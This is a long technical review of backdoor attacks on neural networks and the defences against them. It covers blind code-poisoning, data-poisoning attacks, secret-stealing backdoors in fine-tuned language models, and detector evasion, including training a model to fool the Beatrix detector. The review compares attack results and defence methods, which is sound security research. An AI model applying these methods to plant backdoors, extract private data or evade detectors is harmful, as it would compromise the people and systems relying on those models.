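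Very few of the original test reviews mentioned Ed Wood, so the 98 percent probably comes mostly from reviews into which the researchers inserted his name. They also show two unaltered reviews that activated the backdoor. In one, the reviewer called a film awful and said even Ed Wood could have done better, but the model classified it as positive.

The trigger has to be rare. If many ordinary reviews mentioned the name, the main task and the backdoor would require different labels for many of the same inputs, and the model couldn't do well at both. The owner would also be more likely to notice the errors. The researchers tried to prevent accidental activation of the bandana trigger, but a semantic backdoor is meant to be activated by people who know nothing about it, so the attacker gives up control over when that happens.

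Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say the same approach could affect models that screen résumés or detect abusive comments. The approach doesn't depend on code poisoning. They and three colleagues had already used semantic backdoors in federated learning, where many participants train a model together.

### How much did the algorithm help?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared MGDA to fixed loss weights on the two-digit reader. Training used three losses, one for the main task and one for each backdoor, and the fixed version weighted each at about one third. All figures are percentages.

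| Weights | Clean accuracy | Multiplication success | Addition success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.76 | 0.99 | 9.59 |
| Fixed, one third each | 94.48 | 94.03 | 93.13 |
| MGDA | 96.04 | 95.47 | 95.17 |

"Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models" reports that MGDA improved clean accuracy by at least 3 percent, but the paper's own table gives a difference of 1.6 percentage points. The differences for the two backdoors are also below 3, at 1.4 and 2.0 points.

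MGDA gave the best result in every column. Its model's clean accuracy was 0.28 points higher than that of the model without a backdoor, though this may be only variation between training runs. The attack ran throughout training, so MGDA's tendency to favour small gradients did no visible harm here.

The table includes only one choice of fixed weights, so it doesn't show how tuned weights would have performed, although a blind attacker couldn't have tuned them. In a second comparison, MGDA also outperformed replacing a fixed share of each batch with triggered examples, whatever the share.

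Still, equal weights gave success rates of 93 to 94 percent and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.3 points, so an attacker could have planted working backdoors in this model without MGDA. MGDA made the attack better and removed the need to guess the weights, but the experiment doesn't show that a blind attack would fail without it. A stronger test would use tasks whose losses differ much more in size.

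### The cost in time and memory

An ordinary training step uses one forward pass to compute the model's outputs and one backward pass to compute the gradient. With a single backdoor, the attack adds one forward pass for the triggered examples and two backward passes to find the weights. Backward passes take more computation than forward passes, so the basic attack probably more than doubles the computation for each batch it affects. It also needs more memory, because each forward pass stores intermediate results for the gradient calculation.

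An attacker can avoid the extra backward passes by reusing weights that MGDA has already found, and can reduce the total computation by attacking only late in training or only in some batches. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested a reduced version of the attack on the film-review model. It replaced half of the examples in 10 percent of the batches, so the number of batches stayed the same, and it needed substantially less extra time and memory. Clean accuracy ranged from 90.4 to 91.2 percent across their runs, compared with 90.7 to 91.4 percent without the attack.

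A victim could notice slower training only if they knew how long it should take. The expected time depends heavily on the hardware and the batch size, and many popular frameworks don't publish reliable figures. The additional passes also change the sequence of calculations that the program records, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a defence that checks this record.

### Later attacks use the model to carry data out

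Much of the later work on malicious training code is about stealing information rather than causing wrong labels. If the victim trains on a machine with no outside connection, the attack code can't send the data anywhere. But the victim may later offer the trained model as an online service, and the attacker can then query it.

*Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (Luzon, Amit and colleagues, 2024) builds on the idea of training one model for two tasks. A second loss trains an image classifier to return pieces of its training images when the input contains a special index pattern. One model stored 5,000 images from CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, but its clean accuracy fell from 71.4 to 62.2 percent. A model that marks regions in brain scans memorised its whole training set of about 3,000 images, and its performance fell by 4.2 percent.

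Luzon and colleagues gave the second loss a fixed weight of 100 instead of using MGDA, in experiments on several network designs. This suggests that a fixed weight can carry over from one model to another, at least for a similar task. Accuracy dropped much more than in the blind attack, but making a classifier reproduce pictures is also a much harder second task, so the comparison doesn't show which weighting method is better.

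The attack by Chen and Pattabiraman reveals whether a particular example was in the training data, which can be sensitive if the data are medical records. The altered loss makes the model memorise an artificial example paired with each training example. The attacker can later recreate the artificial example for any given example and check whether the model has memorised it.

Changing the loss alone worked only moderately well. The attack identified 52 percent of the training examples at a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, and it considerably raised the error on ordinary inputs. Many image networks rescale their inner values using the average and spread of the current batch, and the artificial examples distorted these statistics. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had a similar problem when every example in a batch had the same label, and they avoided it by altering only part of the batch. Chen and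 Pattabiraman changed the model's structure as well as the loss, so that the two kinds of examples had separate statistics. The attack then identified more than 99 percent of training examples on average, and accuracy fell by less than one percent. Adjusting the weights of the two losses instead was somewhat less effective and reduced accuracy more.

*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on companies that download a language model and fine-tune it on their own records. Many such models come with code the user has to run. In this attack, that code adds a hidden training objective that makes the model memorise secrets such as access keys and phone numbers. The attacker later recovers them through ordinary queries.

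Li, Zhou and colleagues tested the attack with artificial secrets that made up about 0.37 percent of the text, because public datasets contain few real ones. They recovered more than 98 percent of these secrets in each of their three main tests, and the model's score on its normal task fell by at most 2.9 percent. With other models, the largest drop was 6 percent. But the attack has limited capacity. When secrets made up 0.68 percent of the text, the smallest model returned only about 67 percent of them.

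The attack lengthened training by 13.8 percent and used 0.55 percent more memory, so hidden objectives can add less overhead than the basic blind attack does. Differentially private training, which limits each example's influence and adds noise to it, stopped the attack completely. But it also removed more than half of the gain from fine-tuning on tasks where the model had to learn a new skill.

A malicious server in federated learning has a similar opportunity. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) describes how the server can alter the training code it supplies and reconstruct the participants' data.

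### Other parts of the training code

An attacker can also change parts of the training code other than the loss. *Dropout Attacks* (2023) targets dropout, which normally switches off neurons at random. The attack leaves the training data unchanged and chooses which neurons to switch off. It keeps their number the same, so dropout appears to work normally. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) considers attacks on all the random numbers used in training, including those that set the order of the examples and the starting values of the parameters. The attacker there mainly aims to make the model less accurate, private or fair.

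An attacker can also hide the malicious code in a small package that the machine-learning framework depends on. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025) show in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* that such a package can change values elsewhere in the program and make a model easier to attack. A victim who reviewed every line of the loss code could still miss the change.

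## What does control over training achieve that poisoned data cannot?

The claim that a backdoor attack requires control over training can mean that the published method changes the loss or the training loop. It can also mean only that the threat model gives the attacker this control, whether or not the method uses it. Or it can mean that nobody could get the same effect by changing the data alone.

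Whether an attack requires control over training or merely uses it matters to anyone who trains their own models on outside data. If the attack requires that control, they are safe from it as long as their training code is sound. Otherwise, a data supplier may be able to plant the same backdoor another way.

### How surveys and benchmarks draw the line

Guo and colleagues sort attacks by how much control the attacker has. Under full control, the attacker trains the model. Under partial control, someone else trains it, and the attacker can interfere only with the data and sometimes the labels. One method can fit both scenarios. The survey describes WaNet simply as a way of poisoning images with a fixed warp. It also allows mislabeled images under partial control, as long as there are too few for anyone to notice.

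Two footnotes in the survey discuss attacks that may need control over training. The first attack puts exactly 10 poisoned images into every batch of 128. Guo and colleagues rule this out under partial control, because a data supplier doesn't assemble the batches. But a supplier who poisons 7.8 percent of the dataset gets the same average, with 7 to 13 poisoned images in most batches, so the practical difference is probably small. The second attack, by Tan and Shokri, penalises differences between the latent representations of clean and triggered images. Guo and colleagues write that this makes more sense under full control. This limit is harder to get around, because the penalty is a term in the loss, which a supplier can't add by poisoning data.

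*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) classifies backdoor attacks as "data poisoning" or "training controllable". In a training-controllable attack, the attacker controls both the training process and the data, and can therefore learn the trigger and the model's parameters together. Of the 20 attacks in the library, 12 count as data poisoning, 7 as training controllable and 1 as both. WaNet, LIRA, the input-aware attack and the blind attack are all in the training-controllable group.

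That definition doesn't fit all four attacks. A blind attacker never touches the stored data, and a WaNet attacker draws the warp at random instead of learning it. *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) more specifically includes WaNet because its attacker controls training to ensure that only the chosen warp activates the backdoor, a reference to the noise mode. The category therefore describes what the published method does and leaves open whether another method could do the same. Even then, the boundary is unclear, as the 2024 paper mentions the Poison Ink attack as an example of data poisoning in its text but lists it as training controllable in its table.

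Other researchers disagree about the input-aware attack in the same way. *Invisible Backdoor Attack With Sample Specific Triggers* argues that the attack is less of a threat in practice because it needs control of the loss. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, exclude it from their scenario because it trains the classifier and the trigger generator together. But Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, used its triggers in an ordinary data-poisoning attack by adding them to a few training images.

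### Could a fixed dataset produce the same backdoor?

A dataset is a list of images and labels that somebody completes before training starts. If an attack only adds pairs of images and labels to the training, an attacker can store those pairs in advance. This even covers some changes to the loss. Doubling the weight of the backdoor loss, for example, has the same effect on the total as listing every triggered image twice:

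L(f(x), y) + 2 · L(f(T(x)), c) = L(f(x), y) + L(f(T(x)), c) + L(f(T(x)), c)

A dataset can't contain anything that must be computed from the victim's model during training, such as its latent representations, its gradients, or a trigger that keeps adapting to the model's current state.

WaNet needs none of these. With its three modes in their usual proportions, a stored version of CIFAR-10 would have 35,000 clean images, 5,000 with the true warp and the attacker's label, and 10,000 with disturbed warps and correct labels. Training on this dataset with the victim's own program and ordinary loss could implant the backdoor.

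The stored version would still differ slightly from the original program, which chooses a mode and draws new noise each time an image comes up. Over hundreds of passes, the model trains on nearly every image in all three forms. With a fixed dataset, it would train on the same 10,000 disturbed images on every pass, and might memorise some of them instead of learning to reject disturbed warps in general. An attacker could reduce this problem by including several versions of each image, but the dataset would grow.

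Qi and colleagues ran WaNet as plain data poisoning on CIFAR-10. They had to poison 2 percent of the images to get a meaningful success rate, compared with 0.3 percent for most other attacks they tested, and the poisoned images formed a clearly separate cluster in the latent representation. They don't mention noise-mode images, so they probably tested the warp alone. For a real data supplier, the main obstacle to using the complete method may be that it alters 30 percent of the training images.

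The input-aware attack is harder to reproduce with poisoned data alone because its generator and classifier adapt to each other for about 600 passes. A data supplier could train both privately, then use the finished generator to add triggered and cross-trigger images to the dataset. But the generator would no longer adapt to the victim's model, which would learn from a fixed set of triggers.

This loss seems to matter little for the basic backdoor. When Qi and colleagues put input-aware triggers on 150 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded on 97.5 percent of triggered test images. Clean accuracy was 91.8 percent, compared with 92.0 percent without poisoning. But they added no cross-trigger images, and Nguyen and Tran had found that without those, a trigger made for one image also works on others. The experiment therefore shows that data poisoning can plant a backdoor with varied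 triggers, but not whether it can also make each trigger useless on every other image.

To reproduce LIRA's training on CIFAR-10 with poisoned data alone, an attacker would have to supply 100,000 images, half of them with triggers, which no ordinary data supplier could do unnoticed. Saving the images would also round off the faint noise that LIRA uses as its trigger. And the supplier could not train the trigger generator and the victim's model together, as LIRA does for a short stage.

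The penalties on latent representations come closest to requiring training control. DEFEAT applies its penalty to the classifier, so the attacker needs access to the loss that trains the victim's model. The Wasserstein Backdoor is a less clear case because its penalty changes only the generator. A data supplier could apply the same penalty to a generator and a surrogate model (one trained privately to stand in for the victim's), then store the triggered images. But the victim's model might not represent those images in the same way as the surrogate.

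Qi and colleagues write that attackers with control over training have already made clean and triggered images completely indistinguishable in the latent representation, and they leave open whether data poisoning can do the same. Their claim about training control is too strong for at least one attack they cite, the Wasserstein Backdoor, which reduced the difference without removing it. The evidence therefore shows that training control helps to hide a backdoor, but it doesn't rule out that data poisoning could hide one equally well.

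The main advantage of code poisoning is that it reaches models trained on private data that an outsider can't alter. A blind attacker has no access to the training data. Someone who could alter the data could add most of the examples that the malicious code creates, but not the loss weights that the code calculates from the current gradients, or the optional extra loss that hides the backdoor from a particular detector.

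### Data-only attacks with similar abilities

Since 2021, several groups have built data-poisoning attacks with features that earlier attackers got by controlling training. The table gives results on CIFAR-10. The researchers used different networks, so small differences in success rates mean little.

| Attack | Images altered | Share of training set | Labels of altered images | Attack success rate |
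|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware triggers, stored | 150 | 0.3% | Changed | 97.5% |
| Sample-specific noise | 150 | 0.3% | Changed | 95.3% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 300 | 0.6% | Half changed | 76.5% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 450 | 0.9% | One third changed | 97.5% |
| COMBAT | 2,500 | 5% | Unchanged | 97.7% |
| COMBAT, few images | 25 | 0.05% | Unchanged | 72.3% |
| Lilith, unseen triggers | 500 | 1% | Changed | 97.1% |

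#### Sample-specific noise

*Invisible Backdoor Attack With Sample Specific Triggers* uses steganography, the practice of hiding messages in pictures. The attacker trains an encoder to hide a short text, such as the name of the target class, in an image as faint noise, and a decoder to read the text back. The encoder produces different noise for each image. The attacker adds the resulting pictures to the dataset with the target label, and the victim's model learns to connect the hidden text with that label.

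The attacker finishes the encoder before the victim starts training and needs no information about the victim's loss, training schedule or model design. In the original experiments, 10 percent of the images were poisoned. The test sets, 200 classes of ImageNet photographs and the faces of 100 people, were much harder than CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues reported the figure of 95.3 percent for only 150 images.

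Here, "sample-specific" means only that different images have different triggers. Unlike the input-aware attack, this one does not require a trigger to fail on other images, and its training data include no correctly labelled images that carry another image's trigger. Since all the noise patterns encode the same text, the model may well learn a feature they share. The results of Qi and colleagues fit this explanation, because the strongest detector they tested found all the poisoned images by their latent representations.

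#### Cover samples

Qi and colleagues asked whether data poisoning must always leave such a separate cluster, as it does when the trigger alone decides the label. They put the trigger on images from all classes but gave only some of them the target label. The others, which they call regularization samples and other researchers call cover samples, kept their correct labels. One truck with the trigger may be labeled "airplane" while another is still labeled "truck". The trigger is no longer enough to predict the label, so the model has to combine it with other features of the image.

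Cover samples resemble the near misses in WaNet and the input-aware attack. A near miss, however, carries something other than the real trigger, so the model can learn a consistent rule for telling the two apart. Cover samples carry the same kind of trigger as the mislabeled images, and the images to mislabel are chosen at random. This weakens the backdoor, so Qi and colleagues compensate by using weaker, varied versions of the trigger in the training data and the full trigger at test time.

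One version of the attack, Adaptive-Blend, mixes a faint second picture into the image, and the other, Adaptive-Patch, uses several small patches. Both used 150 mislabeled images, with 150 cover samples for Adaptive-Blend and 300 for Adaptive-Patch. The strongest of four detectors found almost all the poisoned images from six older attacks but few or none of the mislabeled images from these two. Clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the unpoisoned model's.

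Hiding the backdoor made it less reliable. Adaptive-Blend succeeded on 89.0 percent of triggered images with no cover samples, 76.5 percent with 150, and 56.5 percent with 450. Using the full trigger in training as well as at test time, with cover samples, lowered the rate to 52.1 percent. The attacker can't make up for this by adding many more poisoned images, because at about 1,000 mislabeled images the trigger became easier to detect again.

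The results also varied with the dataset and the network. Adaptive-Patch succeeded on only 63.1 percent of triggered GTSRB images, even with a larger share of poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was 96.4 percent with one alternative network design and 63.6 percent with another. An analysis that searched for the best possible dividing line between clean and poisoned images, using knowledge a defender wouldn't have, still found some difference. Cover samples can therefore do part of what a latent penalty does, but they can weaken the attack, and the attacker can't measure by how much on the victim's model.

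#### A generator trained against a surrogate

*COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a data-only version of LIRA. It keeps the joint training but moves it to the attacker's computer, where the attacker alternates between training a trigger generator and a surrogate classifier. The attacker then uses the finished generator to poison a dataset, and the victim trains a new model on that dataset from scratch.

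COMBAT is also a clean-label attack, meaning that the attacker keeps all labels correct and alters only images that already belong to the target class. This makes the attack much harder, because a model can recognise an airplane without using the trigger. When Huynh and colleagues tried a clean-label attack with a BadNets patch, it succeeded on only 5.5 percent of triggered images.

The generator minimises a loss with three parts:

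L(f(T(x)), c) + λ₁ · size of the noise + λ₂ · L(h(T(x)), y)

The first part makes the surrogate f give triggered images the target label c. The second keeps the noise small. Under the third, a classifier h trained only on clean data should still give each triggered image its correct label y. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third parts count. While the generator learns, the surrogate trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned images, as the victim's model later will.

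Without the third part, the generator can produce adversarial noise that fools any model. Huynh and colleagues tested this by applying the triggers to models trained on unpoisoned data. When they left the third part out, the triggers still worked on 91.3 percent of images, so the poisoning had contributed almost nothing. When they included it, the triggers worked on 6.6 percent of images with clean models and 97.7 percent with poisoned ones. Most of the full attack's effect therefore comes from the backdoor. This answers part of the referee's objection that the input-aware attack's triggers were hard to tell apart from adversarial noise.

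At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, the attacker has to alter half of the airplanes, because all 2,500 altered images come from that one class of 5,000. With only 25 altered images and stronger noise, COMBAT succeeded on 72.3 percent of triggered images, while the best of five competing clean-label attacks reached 47.9 percent. On ten classes of ImageNet photographs, COMBAT succeeded on 83.8 percent at the 5 percent rate.

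These figures are for an attacker who knows the victim's network design and uses it for the surrogate. With other designs, the attack usually worked almost as well, with success rates on CIFAR-10 from 87.1 to 98.7 percent. It clearly failed against a vision transformer (a newer kind of image network) trained on ImageNet photographs, where the rate fell to 23.1 percent. Huynh and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset of 13,000 images, and the attack did reach 99.8 percent against the same kind of network on the much larger CelebA dataset.

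In COMBAT, alternating the training of the generator and the surrogate also worked better than training the generator against a fixed, clean surrogate, especially when the noise was faint. This is indirect evidence that LIRA's joint stage is useful, and it suggests that the attacker doesn't have to run that stage on the victim's own model. However, LIRA's noise is much fainter. Its limit is probably about one grey level, while COMBAT's main experiments allow changes of up to 10 levels. With a limit of 4 levels, COMBAT's success rate was 83.2 percent.

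#### Triggers that were never in the training data

In the input-aware attack, the same generator produces triggers during training and at test time. Feng and colleagues asked whether a data supplier could plant a backdoor with one trigger and activate it later with others. Their attacker trains a surrogate model on separate data, designs a single trigger for the poisoned images, and then builds other triggers that have a similar effect on the surrogate's latent representations.

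The idea is that the training trigger moves all kinds of images into one small region of the latent representation, well inside the target class. Any other trigger that moves images into the same region should work too. Let γ be the lead that the target label's score has over the next-best label's at the centre of the region, and let ρ be the distance from that centre within which nearly all images with the new trigger fall. If no score can change faster than L per unit of distance, the target's score can fall by at most Lρ and a rival's can rise by at most Lρ. The target label still wins if

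γ > 2Lρ

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Feng and colleagues don't calculate L for real networks. They use the formula to explain which triggers should carry over.

In experiments with five datasets and five network designs, poisoning 0.5 percent of the images was enough for the unseen triggers to succeed at least 90 percent of the time in every combination. On CIFAR-10 with 1 percent of the images poisoned, the training trigger succeeded on 99.5 percent of images and the unseen triggers on 97.1 percent. Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in that test and by up to 5.3 points in the other tests.

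The new triggers had to come from the family's chosen range of patterns. Random variations within that range worked 75.0 percent of the time, and 93.5 percent after the researchers removed those with the wrong effect on the surrogate. Patterns from outside the range worked 10.1 percent of the time, about chance for ten classes.

Lilith's main results don't include Huynh and colleagues' test on clean models, so it is hard to tell how much of the attack's success comes from the backdoor and how much from adversarial noise. If the backdoor accounts for most of it, a data supplier can have many working triggers without a generator that trains with the victim's model. Lilith doesn't reproduce the strict input-aware attach, though. Nguyen and Tran trained their model not to respond to other triggers, whereas Feng and colleagues rely on an ordinary backdoored model responding to them.

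### Why gradient shaping stops poisoned data but not the loss code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested data poisoning and code poisoning against the same defence, called gradient shaping. It assumes that poisoned examples are rare and limits how much any single example can influence training. The training program computes a gradient for each example and shortens it if it is longer than a limit S. It then adds random noise:

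shaped gradient = clip(gradient, S) + noise

"Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models" tests a defense that limits the size of gradients during training and adds noise to them. The paper fine-tunes a ResNet18 model on ImageNet with a gradient limit of 10 and a small amount of noise. It reports that this was enough to counter an attacker who had poisoned 1 percent of the training data, though it gives no success rate for that attack. Malicious loss code still planted a backdoor that worked on 99.15 percent of triggered images, without measurably reducing the model's accuracy of about 66 percent on clean images.

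With 1 percent of the data poisoned, a batch of 128 images contains about 1.3 poisoned images on average. Clipping limits each image's gradient to a length of 10, so the poisoned images can contribute at most about 13 on average to the sum for the batch, while the clean images can contribute up to about 1,270. Without clipping, a few poisoned images with very long gradients could have far more influence than their number suggests.

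The loss code adds a backdoor loss to every batch, so there are no rare examples for the defence to suppress. Each gradient the defence receives already combines the main task and the backdoor. Clipping shortens this gradient without changing its direction, so the backdoor's share stays the same. The random noise varies between steps and partly cancels out over time, while the gradients keep moving the model towards the backdoor.

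The comparison is uneven because one attacker influences 1 percent of the examples and the other influences every batch. A data supplier who poisoned 10 or 30 percent of the images might also have overcome gradient shaping. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expect the version of their attack that alters only some batches to be easier to stop. The amount of poisoned training seems to be what defeats the defence here, and an attacker who controls the code can poison as much of the training as they want without supplying any images.

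### What each route costs the attacker

A data supplier needs the least access. Twenty-five altered images can be enough for a partly reliable backdoor, and the supplier doesn't need to know who will use them. Designing a good trigger has usually required a surrogate model and suitable data, but newer attacks need less. The attacker in *Narcissus* (2022) trains a surrogate on public images of other things and fine-tunes it on examples of the target class. Even without the fine-tuning, the resulting trigger succeeded on 85.9 percent of CIFAR-10 images. *Checkerboard* (2026) needs neither a surrogate nor any data, because the attacker calculates the trigger from a formula. It reports better results than earlier clean-label attacks with similarly faint triggers. Designing the training trigger for Lilith took about 15 minutes.

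An attacker who only supplies data leaves evidence in the victim's dataset, which the victim can examine after something goes wrong. Wrong labels are especially easy to spot, and Guo and colleagues expect attacks that rely on them to fail if somebody inspects the data. Correct labels avoid this problem, but COMBAT's best results with them require changing half the images in a class. The supplier also can't check whether the backdoor worked. The victim may choose a network to which the trigger doesn't transfer, as happened with the vision transformer, or mix the poisoned images with so much other data that they have little effect.

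An attacker who is hired to train a model, or who publishes one, needs a victim who trusts them with all of the training. This route is the most reliable because the attacker can test the model before handing it over and start again if the backdoor is weak. The victim never sees the poisoned images, but they have the model, which may contain traces of the backdoor, and they can usually identify who supplied it.

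An attacker who contributes malicious code has to get it into software that the victim uses, and has no influence after that. They can't test the finished model, but they can make up for this by applying the backdoor loss to as many batches as necessary. The attack leaves no trace in the victim's data, but the code is readable evidence, and it may sit in a public repository long before and after anyone trains a model with it. If a reviewer removes the code or the victim switches to a different loss function before training starts, the model gets no backdoor.

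## Which defences detect or remove these backdoors?

Many defences need access to the training data or control of the training run, so they can't help someone who receives only a finished model. Some, such as spectral signatures, search the training set for poisoned examples. Others change how the model is trained. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which Wu and colleagues include in BackdoorBench, isolates poisoned examples by their loss, which drops unusually fast in the early passes, and then trains the model to unlearn them. A customer who ordered a model from a hired trainer can use neither kind of defence, because the trainer kept the poisoned data and has already finished the training. The victim of a blind attack has the training data, but it contains no poisoned examples to find.

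The recipient of a model has its weights, usually some clean images, and the inputs that arrive once the model is in use. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the defender 30 clean images per class, while *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) allows 5 percent of the training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The victim of a blind attack has more data than most defenders, because they can repair the model with their whole training set as long as they don't run the malicious loss code again.

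### Beatrix and the statistics of inner activations

Beatrix, the detector that Ma and colleagues designed, examines incoming images. Each inner layer of an image network has a number of channels, and each channel is a grid of values that shows where in the image the network found a certain feature. Earlier detectors mostly compared the average values of clean and triggered images. Beatrix also records which channels are active in the same places, using a table called a Gram matrix:

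Gᵢⱼ = Σ vᵢ(k) · vⱼ(k)

Here vᵢ(k) is the value of channel i at position k, and the sum runs over all positions. In an invented example with two channels and two positions, a clean airplane gives (2, 0) in both channels, and a triggered truck gives (2, 0) in one and (0, 2) in the other. Each channel averages 1 for both images, but the Gram matrix entry for the two channels is 4 for the airplane and 0 for the truck.

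The method also computes higher-order versions, which raise the activations to a power before multiplying them, giving more weight to strong ones. Ma and colleagues found that four orders were enough. For each class, the defender uses clean images to compute each entry's median and typical distance from that median. An entry is abnormal if it is more than ten times that distance from the median. If the median is 50 and the typical distance is 1, the normal range is 40 to 60, and an entry of 90 gets a score of (90 − 60) / 60, or 0.5. An image's score is the average of its entries' scores, and the defender sets the alarm threshold using only clean images.

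Ma and colleagues trained input-aware models with the original code and reproduced the attack well. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 93.9 percent, attack success was 99.4 percent, and 88.6 percent of images with another image's trigger kept their correct label. Beatrix caught 99.0 percent of triggered images, but STRIP caught only 20.9 percent, which supports Nguyen and Tran's claim that their attack evades STRIP.

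Beatrix also raised a false alarm for about 5 percent of the clean CIFAR-10 images, judging by its reported precision. Half of the images in the test carried triggers. If only one input in 10,000 did, Beatrix would raise about 500 false alarms for every correct one. On GTSRB, its false alarm rate was only about 0.2 percent.

In a second test, the defender had a collection of clean and triggered images and had to find the attacker's target class. Ma and colleagues trained one input-aware model for each possible target, 43 on GTSRB and 10 on CIFAR-10.

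| Method | GTSRB targets found | GTSRB false alarms | CIFAR-10 targets found | CIFAR-10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 8 of 43 | 78 | 4 of 10 | 12 |
| Beatrix | 41 of 43 | 6 | 10 of 10 | 2 |

The comparison gives Beatrix an advantage, because Beatrix uses triggered images and Neural Cleanse doesn't. A customer checking a model before using it has no triggered images, so Beatrix can't help until the attacker starts to use the backdoor. However, Beatrix needed only eight clean images per class to find the target, and it still worked when 5 of 30 supposedly clean images carried triggers.

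An attacker who controls training can also train the model to evade a detector. Ma and colleagues tried this against Beatrix by adding a loss that penalises differences between the Gram matrices of triggered images and those of real images of the target class. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent. The last two columns show the share of triggered images that Beatrix caught when the defender accepted false alarms on 5 percent or 1 percent of clean images.

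| Weight of the extra loss | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Caught, 5% false alarms | Caught, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92.7 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 87.2 |
| 0.1 | 91.8 | 96.2 | 94.3 | 76.6 |
| 0.5 | 89.8 | 94.6 | 83.3 | 51.7 |
| 1 | 69.5 | 85.1 | 40.5 | 14.0 |

Ma and colleagues stress that the model deteriorates badly by the time Beatrix fails. But at a weight of 0.5, almost half of the triggered images escape the stricter threshold, and clean accuracy is only 4 points below that of the ordinary input-aware model. A customer with nothing to compare the model with might accept it. The attack did less well on GTSRB, where the same weight lowered clean accuracy by 5 points and Beatrix still caught 93.6 percent of the triggered images.

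### Reconstructing the trigger in latent space

Arazzi and Nocera (2026) explain in *LoRA as Oracle* that when the real trigger covers the whole input, a search like Neural Cleanse's returns a large, diffuse mask that doesn't capture it. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that such tools work against reusable patches but struggle with triggers that depend on the input.

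*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) presents FeatureRE, which searches for the trigger in the model's latent representation instead of in the pixels. Triggers may look different on every image, but the model has to map them all to the same label. FeatureRE therefore assumes that part of the latent representation takes nearly the same values for all triggered images. The defender trains a small network, which may alter the whole picture slightly, to make the model predict the suspected label and to push one part of the latent representation towards common values. This network serves as a substitute for the attacker's trigger generator, and the defender can use its images to retrain the model.

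BTI-DBF, from *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), first finds the part of the model's latent representation that is enough to classify clean images correctly. It then trains a generator to alter images so that this part stays the same while the rest changes as much as possible. If the model has a backdoor, these changes are likely to activate it. The method doesn't need a separate search for each label, which saves a lot of time when there are many classes.

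Both methods require the backdoor to occupy a recognisable part of the latent representation. This is weaker than assuming a fixed patch, and WaNet and the input-aware attack don't deliberately violate it. An attacker might violate it by adding a latent penalty such as DEFEAT's, which leaves less of a difference for the search to find.

### An input's path through the layers

In *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, Mo and colleagues (2024) present TED, a method that measures how close an input is to clean examples of the class the model predicted. At every layer, TED ranks the defender's clean images by their distance from the input and records the rank of the nearest one with the predicted label.

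Suppose the defender has 200 clean images from ten classes, and TED ranks them by their distance from the input at each layer. For a real airplane, the nearest clean airplane ranks near the top at almost every layer. A truck with a trigger that makes the model classify it as an airplane starts out among the trucks, so the nearest airplane might rank 60th in an early layer and first only near the end. TED learns which sequences of ranks are normal for clean images and flags inputs with unusual sequences. It uses ranks instead of distances because distances in different layers have different scales.

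TED doesn't try to reconstruct the trigger, so the trigger can be a patch, a warp or faint noise. Latent penalties may not help the attacker much against TED either. The Wasserstein Backdoor matches clean and triggered images in the penultimate layer but doesn't constrain earlier layers. DEFEAT keeps the triggered truck close to other trucks for longer, which should make its late move to the airplanes stand out more. To evade TED, an attacker would have to make the image's whole path through the network look normal. Like Beatrix, though, TED can work only when a triggered input arrives.

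### Repair by pruning and fine-tuning

A defender can also try to repair a model without first finding the trigger. The simplest repair, fine-tuning, trains the model a little longer on clean images. Lin and colleagues compared fine-tuning with other repairs under BackdoorBench's settings, with 10 percent of the training data poisoned. The table gives the attack success rate (in percent) on CIFAR-10 after each repair. Blended is a data-poisoning attack that mixes a faint second picture into the whole image.

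| Repair | BadNets | Blended | Input-aware | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 89.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.5 | 96.1 | 1.7 | 17.1 |
| Fine-Pruning | 57.1 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.3 | 99.9 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| NAD | 2.1 | 97.7 | 1.7 | 23.0 |
| ANP | 5.9 | 84.9 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| CLP | 77.5 | 99.7 | 2.2 | 78.4 |
| i-BAU | 1.2 | 50.5 | 27.1 | 5.2 |
| TSBD | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

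NAD uses a fine-tuned copy of the model as a teacher. ANP deletes neurons that react strongly to small changes in their weights. CLP also deletes neurons but needs no data, because it selects them using only their weights. i-BAU searches for small image changes that make the model misclassify and trains the model to ignore them.

Lin and colleagues' own method, TSBD, first trains a copy of the model to do badly on clean images and records which weights change most. The neurons that change most tend to be the ones that matter for the backdoor. TSBD takes the top 15 percent of these neurons in the original model and sets to zero the 70 percent of their weights that changed most. This removed the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy to 81 to 83 percent in four test cases. Ordinary fine-tuning restored the accuracy but also revived part of the backdoor, with attack success rates of up to 7.6 percent.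 Lin and colleagues therefore added a penalty on large gradients, which kept the rates below 3 percent.

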